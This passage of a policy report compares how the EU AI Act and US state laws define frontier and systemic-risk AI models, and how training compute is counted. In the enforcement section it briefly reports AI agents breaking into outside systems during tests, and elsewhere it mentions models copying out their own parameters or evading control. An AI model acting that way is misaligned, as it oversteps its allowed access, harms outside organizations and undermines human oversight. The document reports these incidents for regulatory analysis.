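- the model's reach, which the annex presumes to have a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The annex does not assign weights to these criteria. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" and describes designation as a complement to the threshold, for models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet it. In an FAQ about AI agents, the European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

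The criteria on users could make this tier much broader than the compute test does, because a modest model inside a popular app might reach millions of people. It is unclear whether the Commission could designate such a model based on its number of users alone, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Lenhart and colleagues call this phrase vague and confusing. People drafting the code of practice for general-purpose models argued over whether risks such as discrimination and manipulative design could count as "specific", since they also occur in automated systems that companies have used for decades.

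If the Commission designated a popular but unremarkable model, the company behind it could cite this phrase in its defense. The Commission could reply that Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact", which suggests that impact can be enough. The wording supports both arguments, but the dispute may not come up soon. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had given low priority that year to further rules on the designation criteria.

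### Notifying the Commission and contesting the label

Suppose another company plans to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation on twice as much data, which would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company can calculate this before training starts. Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after it knows that the model will cross the threshold. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to make it. If the company planned to stay just below the threshold, it would still have to monitor its compute throughout the model's life, in case later training pushed the total over.

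The company can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and the most direct argument is that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It should support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises companies to describe the model's design, data and expected use of tools. It considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.3 times the threshold should have a better chance than one at ten times. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe enough to leave the tier, because it regards safeguards as part of complying with the tier's duties.

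The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the company's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must let the company see a draft decision and respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the company learns of the decision, but the company must notify again if the facts change substantially. A company that never notifies can face a fine, and the Commission can designate its model anyway.

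When the Commission has designated a model as having systemic risk under the Annex XIII criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The guidelines describe no similar review for a model that was classified because of its training compute and is no longer among the most advanced. They link the provider's arguments against classification to its notification and compare the model with the most advanced ones at that time.

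### What each tier requires

Most of the basic duties concern information, while the additional duties for systemic-risk models concern safety and security. The open-source column applies only to models that meet the Act's conditions for the exemption and have no systemic risk.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
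| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
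| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation must include the number of parameters, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, can therefore ask for this number, which many companies no longer publish.

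Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, which in the Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run. They must also report harm to people and serious cybersecurity breaches. According to the Commission, these breaches include cases in which someone steals the model's parameters or the model itself copies them out.

Providers can show that they comply by following the code of practice. A provider that does not sign it has to explain its own methods and can expect more requests for information.

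The open-source exemption removes the two documentation duties and the need for a representative. The legislators reasoned that publishing a model's parameters and architecture already provides much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to ensure. But it reveals little about the training data, so providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content. If the three-billion-parameter model above qualified, its provider would have only these two duties from the table. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

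The exemption requires more than making a model available to download. The license must allow anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only license doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to get separate permission once they pass a certain number of users. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. The provider must also publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use, and it may not charge for the model. Compulsory support contracts count as charging, as does showing advertisements on the only site that hosts the model, but optional paid services do not.

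### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, recall them from the market and require providers to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The detailed procedure for evaluations and fines took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

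The AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which draws on experience representing such providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission would not name the recipients. A week later, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received requests.

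The requests came soon after several AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organizations' systems. On September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to an article about the Euronews report (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

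The investigation may depend on the exclusion at the end of Article 3(63). Constantin reports that lawyers think this research exemption means the Act does not cover what a model does in a test before its developer puts it on the market, because until then it is not legally a general-purpose model.

There are good arguments against this reading. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training is complete. That would be odd if the model fell outside the law until release. The exclusion also covers only models that are not yet on the market, so it might not protect a company that was testing a model it had already released. And the Commission interprets "on the market" broadly, to include a model that a company uses only internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others. But this interpretation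 comes from the guidelines, and a court would give more weight to the Act, which contains the exclusion.

By early December 2026 there were no public reports of a fine or recall under these rules. There also appears to be no public list of systemic-risk models, although Article 52 requires the Commission to publish one and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the press release announcing the start of enforcement, does not mention a list. The AI Office must have some idea which models belong in the tier, since it sent their providers extra questions. Outsiders have to rely mostly on estimates of training compute, which cannot show whether a provider has successfully contested the label.

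The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, seems to have left both tiers unchanged. In the same press release, the European Commission says the package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. The AI Office has also published an FAQ on general-purpose models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the FAQ explains how the office interprets the existing definitions and how the systemic-risk category relates to training compute.

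## How American laws define a frontier model and a large developer

American laws on advanced AI use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic-risk models, and add a test of the company's revenue. Three states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. Their definitions are nearly identical. Congress has passed nothing comparable, although several bills are under discussion.

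### A temporary number from 2023

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" to report to the federal government. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the order defined this term twice.

The order's main definition covered models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

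A company could not easily apply this definition to a model it had not yet trained. The order therefore told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the department did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations covers chips that do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

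No known model had crossed 10^26 when the order set the figure, so it applied only to future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then California legislators had put the same number in a bill. The figure was meant to last only until an agency chose a better one, but it has become the standard threshold in American state law. The order also set a lower threshold for biological models, which none of the three state laws includes.

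### SB 1047 and the $100 million cost test

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 applied to "covered models". The version that the state Senate passed in May covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. If better methods later gave the same performance with a fifth of the compute, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have been covered too.

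Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and legislators amended it repeatedly. The final text, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), dropped the performance test and added a cost test. To be covered, a model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. A separate, lower threshold applied to companies that fine-tuned a covered model. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation.

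*Legal Considerations* explains that replacing "or" with "and" reversed the purpose of the extra test. The performance test would have added efficient models below the compute threshold, while the cost test could only remove models above it. The cost test would also have removed more models as computing became cheaper.

The paper argues that the cost test made no difference at first, because a run of 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for such a run casts some doubt on this. At that price, a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million, and about 2.9 × 10^26 if prices halved. But Heim and Koessler assumed an optimistically low rental rate, while the bill used average prices, so the paper may well be right about 2024. In either case, falling prices would have raised the effective threshold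 without a vote.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected to regulating only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized the bill for not taking into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

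A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. The main change was a lighter burden on their developers. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have prohibited them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish information and report incidents. Lighter duties reduce the damage done by an imperfect category, but they don't address the small, dangerous models that Newsom had mentioned.

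### The four definitions in SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The text, available as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses four definitions to set its scope:

- A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
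- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much compute.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

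California's term "foundation model" is similar to the European "general-purpose AI model" and just as vague. But the AI Act requires a model to perform a wide range of tasks competently, whereas California's definition depends on how the developer trained and designed it. The vagueness matters less in California because the compute threshold is higher. The European Commission has to separate general models from narrow ones at 10^23 FLOP, where both are common. At 10^26 operations, the question will rarely come up unless someone trains an enormous specialized model, such as one for biology or weather forecasting. SB 53 would not cover such a model, however dangerous, if it was not designed for generality.

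SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, regardless of how it compares with other models. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations still qualifies after a hundred better models have come out, while the best model in the world does not qualify if it was trained with 9 × 10^25. SB 53 also lacks the AI Act's two exceptions: a developer cannot get a model exempted by arguing that it is mediocre, and officials cannot designate a model below the threshold. This makes SB 53 easier to apply than the AI Act, but it also makes mistakes in classification harder to correct.

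Even the legislature's experts confused the legal meaning of "frontier model" with the ordinary one. The Assembly committee's analysis of the bill treats "frontier models" and "general purpose AI" as the same thing and gives DeepSeek's R1 as an example. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 450 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 25 times the amount used to train Qwen2.5. It almost certainly falls far short of the bill's definition. In describing SB 1047, the analysis also defines FLOP as "floating-point operations per second", which measures speed rather than total computation.

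A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a sufficiently large training run, before the model is finished. The definition covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model, so nothing in the definition ends that status later.

The revenue test counts all revenue of the developer and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to AI. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. An AI laboratory with no customers is therefore a large frontier developer if a big retailer controls it. An investor that puts billions into a laboratory without gaining control is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2027.

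### Duties of frontier developers and large frontier developers

All frontier developers have some duties under SB 53, and large ones have several more:

| Duty under SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| When releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model | Publish a short report with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
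| Safety plan | None | Publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year |
| Models used inside the company | None | Regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework either |
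| Employees who raise concerns | Do not silence or punish them, and tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

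The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and what it does if they could. SB 53 roughly follows Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests. But the state does not set the capability thresholds or run the tests. Each large developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, publishes them and then has to follow them.

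A smaller frontier developer could comply with the release duty by publishing a one-page report. The report does not cover what the model can do or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. A developer that uses its model only internally does not have to publish the report, because the duty begins when it makes the model available to others.

SB 53's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. The employee protections are in a separate chapter of state law, and an employee can sue any frontier developer for breaching them.

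That chapter also applies more broadly because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models rather than frontier models. An employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer is therefore protected when reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

### How SB 53 narrowed in 2025

Legislators cut the bill back considerably before passing it, to answer opponents' objections. According to the Assembly committee, they raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and limited the incidents that developers must report mostly to those that cause actual harm.

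The amendments also took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes each year, and the legislature will decide whether to make them.

The committee says the two tiers are meant to put stricter duties on "better-resourced" companies while keeping minimum duties for everyone who trains a frontier model. In the law's opening findings, the legislature similarly says the state should avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledges that these companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

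### New York moves from spending to revenue

In June 2025, the legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. As passed, it combined the same two tests as the final SB 1047. A frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and have a compute cost above $100 million, counting only the final training run.

The bill also covered distilled models. If a developer used a frontier model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, the smaller model also counted as a frontier model, as long as its compute cost exceeded $5 million. An earlier text from the New York State Senate had no minimum cost, so even a very cheap distilled model could have qualified.

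The bill's duties applied only to "large developers", which it defined by spending rather than revenue. A large developer had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Any developer that had trained a frontier model from scratch had by definition already spent that much, so the second condition excluded none of these developers.

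A startup that only distilled, copying a rival's abilities into a small model for $6 million, would have had a frontier model but no duties, because it would have become a large developer only after doing this 17 times. The distillation clause would have had more effect on the leading laboratories, which would have needed a written safety protocol for many of their own cheaper distilled models as well as for the originals.

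Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after the legislature agreed with her to change its text. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

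The complaint about specificity is a little surprising, because the original definitions were full of numbers. The amendments did make the law more uniform, however. The New York State Senate (2026) repealed the whole text and replaced it with one that repeats California's four definitions almost word for word. This had several effects on who is covered:

- A model above 10^26 operations now counts however little it cost.
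- A distilled model counts only if it passes 10^26 operations itself.
- A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training but earns little no longer has the full duties.

The amendments also removed the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. As in California, the penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

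New York kept or added some rules of its own. Frontier developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research. Large frontier developers must file a statement that identifies their main owners, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a list of those that have filed. The list will show which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, but not which of their models are above the threshold. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

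### Illinois adds audits, and Michigan counts dollars

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law is the first of the three to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill's engrossed text, which is the version that passes from one chamber to the other, reuses California's definitions (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

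In that text, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish the report with any necessary redactions. Other frontier developers do not need an audit, and the penalties again apply only to large ones. California had dropped a similar requirement a year earlier, so the two states now impose quite different burdens on large developers, even though they define them the same way.

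The New York amendments and the Illinois text share a flaw that was copied along with the definitions. Both set a daily penalty for anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing the required statement, but neither defines that term. The legislators presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since only those developers have to file.

A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature also repeats California's definitions. Under another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a model would qualify if it took more than 10^26 operations or if its compute cost more than $100 million. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used the same two figures but required a model to exceed both.

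The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) defines a large developer by the cost of the compute it uses, rather than the number of operations. The developer must have developed a foundation model with at least $5 million worth of compute. Within the past 12 months, it must also have developed one or more foundation models with at least $100 million worth of compute in total. Both amounts are measured at market prices for cloud computing.

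The $5 million condition excludes companies that train many small models. A company that trained 25 models for $4 million each would spend $100 million and still not qualify. The 12-month condition lets a developer leave the category by spending less for a year, which is impossible under California's definition of a frontier developer.

HB 4668 does not specify whether failed runs and experiments count toward the $100 million. It refers to the computing power of the models a company has developed. The RAISE Act, as passed, counted only final training runs. The difference could be very large for a leading developer, since Epoch AI estimated that final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024.

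The bill's duties were meant to begin in January 2026, but the bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to LegiList's tracking page, *HB 4668* (2025).

### What the company test adds

When a law sets both a compute test and a revenue test, its full duties apply only to high-revenue companies with very large models. A compute test alone would put the same duties on every company that trains a very large model, including one with a few dozen employees, and a revenue test alone would cover supermarkets and oil companies that have never trained a model.

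Which companies a law covers depends heavily on the tests it uses. The table below applies these tests to four imaginary companies, with training costs based on Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations. Each company trained its foundation models from scratch within the past year.

| Company | California, New York and Illinois | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as first passed | Michigan HB 4668 |
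|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with no revenue, one model at 3 × 10^26 operations ($210 million) | Basic duties | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same startup under the control of a retailer with $50 billion in revenue | Full duties | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Company with $2 billion in revenue, one model at 1.2 × 10^26 operations ($84 million) | Full duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
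| Company with $2 billion in revenue, 15 models at 10^25 operations each ($105 million in total) | No duties | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The three state laws largely exempt the independent startup. It has one of the largest models in the world, but it does not have to publish a safety framework, summarize any risk assessments or, in Illinois, hire an auditor. If a large company took control of the startup, the full duties would apply, even though the model would be the same.

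Such an exemption is usually justified on the grounds that compliance costs weigh more on small companies. That is a good reason to spare companies with little money, but revenue is a poor way to identify them, because investors can give an AI company billions of dollars before it sells anything. A startup that can spend $210 million on one training run has enough money to document how it tests for dangerous abilities. The exemption is also broader than the reason given in California's findings, which concerns smaller companies behind the frontier, whereas this startup would be at the frontier.

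Low revenue does not mean low risk, either. A developer that gives its model away may earn very little from it and lose control over who uses it, including people who want help with a pathogen.

Revenue has practical advantages over spending. Companies already record it for their accounts and taxes, whereas the cost tests in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment of what its compute would have cost at market prices. A threshold in dollars of compute also takes more compute to reach whenever computing gets cheaper, as it would have in SB 1047. For example, if the market price of 10^26 operations is $70 million, the model made by the company in the third row is above the compute threshold but costs too little to meet any of the three cost tests. The states could keep the revenue test for the upper tier and add the amount a company has raised or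 spent as an alternative way to qualify. That would cover the startup and still cover the company in the third row.

The exemption probably affects few companies now. In mid-2026 only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If these are right, the compute threshold will exclude fewer developers over time, and whether a developer has to do more than the minimum will increasingly depend on its revenue. Crowell & Moring reads the laws as applying to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world.

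### Proposals in Congress

Federal legislators have also combined a model test with a company test. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

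The FRONTIER Act would make a developer's duties depend on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties include publishing information about models, managing risks, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits. Obernolte, one of the sponsors, said the bill targets "the largest developers and most advanced models". The sponsors wanted uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, which would make the federal definitions more important than the states'.

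The bill moved slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee session on it in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, wanted to add language to it on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

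Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it one of three serious federal proposals on frontier AI. The others are a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from a bipartisan group in the House, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

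These powers would make the definitions matter much more than they do under state law. A company just inside California's upper tier has to publish some documents, but one just inside the MONITOR Act's category could have to wait for permission to sell its product, so it would have far more reason to dispute the boundary.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's definitions would remain in use even if one of the proposals passed. A federal definition could still change them indirectly, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the purposes of the state act. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

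## How training compute is counted, and what happens when a model is modified

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on which operations are counted. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model, 1.5 × 10^24 to fine-tune it and 10^24 to generate some of its training text. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the European threshold for systemic-risk models. Without the text generation, the total is 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The European Commission has published several pages of guidance on what to count, while California's SB 53 covers it in one sentence.

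### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers may use any reasonable method, but the European Commission's guidelines describe two. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × top speed in FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that they achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

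The Commission applies this formula to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. It assumes a top speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50 percent utilization:

200,000 × 3,600 × (300 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23, which is its threshold for general-purpose models. At 45 percent utilization, the result would be 9.7 × 10^22, below the threshold. A developer can measure its own utilization, but outsiders usually have to guess.

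The architecture-based method starts from the model:

training compute = number of full passes × operations per full pass

A full training pass consists of making a prediction and then calculating how to adjust the model's parameters. For dense language models, the formula for training compute simplifies to C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

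This approximation leaves out the operations that relate each token to earlier tokens in the same passage. These operations add little compute when passages are short, but they add more as passages get longer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes pre-training on passages of 8,192 tokens and, for the smallest model, later training on passages of up to 128,000. The Commission considers the approximation suitable when a model has many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. For a million-token passage, one-twelfth is only about 83,000, so every modern language model passes this test. Developers therefore can't use the test to tell when long passages may have made their estimate too low.

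The Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of how precisely the chip stores the numbers. Chips generally perform more operations per second at lower precision, so a developer using the hardware formula needs the chip's top speed at the precision used in training.

The Commission accepts a 30 percent margin of error, so a model reported at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the systemic-risk threshold. The provider has to document its method, assumptions and uncertainty. SB 53 doesn't specify a margin of error or a method.

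### Which operations count

The Commission uses a narrower counting rule for the lower threshold (10^23 FLOP) than for the upper one (10^25 FLOP). For the lower threshold, a developer counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, while for the upper one it counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, which the AI Act calls the cumulative amount. If a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^22 FLOP and used another 4 × 10^22 to generate private training data, the cumulative amount would be 1.2 × 10^23, but the model would apparently still be below the lower threshold.

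Synthetic data is training data generated by a model, and generating it can account for much of the cumulative total of training compute. If the data is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the operations used to generate it, including those for discarded samples. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the generating model is the same size as the model being trained and the developer keeps one sample in ten, each token kept takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate, more than three times as many as training on it.

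A developer that makes its synthetic data public does not have to count the compute used to generate it. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. Two developers could therefore do the same computation and report very different totals if only one of them makes its data public.

*California SB 53* (2025) is much less detailed. It counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The Commission's guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but their general rule covers it.

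| Computation | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Counts | Not mentioned |
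| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Testing the finished model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score attempts | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a stronger model for use in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |

A developer that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training and 10^25 to generate private data can't tell from SB 53 whether it has a frontier model. It could argue that generating data is not training. A regulator could reply that the company used that computing power to train the model, since generating the data had no other purpose.

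It is unclear under both the Commission's approach and SB 53 whether compute from failed runs counts. The Commission leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments in data generation, but it does not specifically discuss a large training run that crashes. If the developer restarts from a saved copy, the compute used before that copy was saved helped to produce the final model and should count. The results of the compute used between the save and the crash are lost, so the developer could reasonably leave that compute out. Under SB 53, an abandoned run is hard to describe as part of another model's "original training run".

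The smallest K2-Horizon model shows how many techniques a counting rule may have to handle at once. Its developers trained one specialist version to follow instructions and another for science and mathematics. They merged the two by combining their parameters, then refined the result by distillation from several teacher models. Under the Commission's rule, the cumulative total includes the training of both specialists but not of any separate teachers. This distinction makes no practical difference here, because the main training took only about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but it could decide the category of a model close to 10^25 FLOP.

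*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended counting computation by default and excluding only specific types. The researchers also warned that the term "cumulative" was hard to apply because developers kept updating their models and using models to generate data for other models. Of the companies that had recently released reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published details of its training methods or how it divided up its compute, so the researchers had thin evidence and relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

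### A trillion parameters, but only 32 billion at work

The training compute of a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active parameters, while vendors often advertise the total. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active ones. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), it was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the approximation gives:

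6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

With the total, it gives:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (15.5 × 10^12) = 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The first figure is less than a third of the systemic-risk threshold, while the second is more than nine times that threshold and close to the American threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the Commission's version of the approximation defines the parameter count as the total number of parameters, which is correct for the dense models the approximation is meant for. For other models, the guidelines leave developers to work out the operations per pass themselves.

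The first figure covers only pre-training. Moonshot AI also used synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which would add to the cumulative total. But to reach the threshold, these would have had to use about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the pre-training compute.

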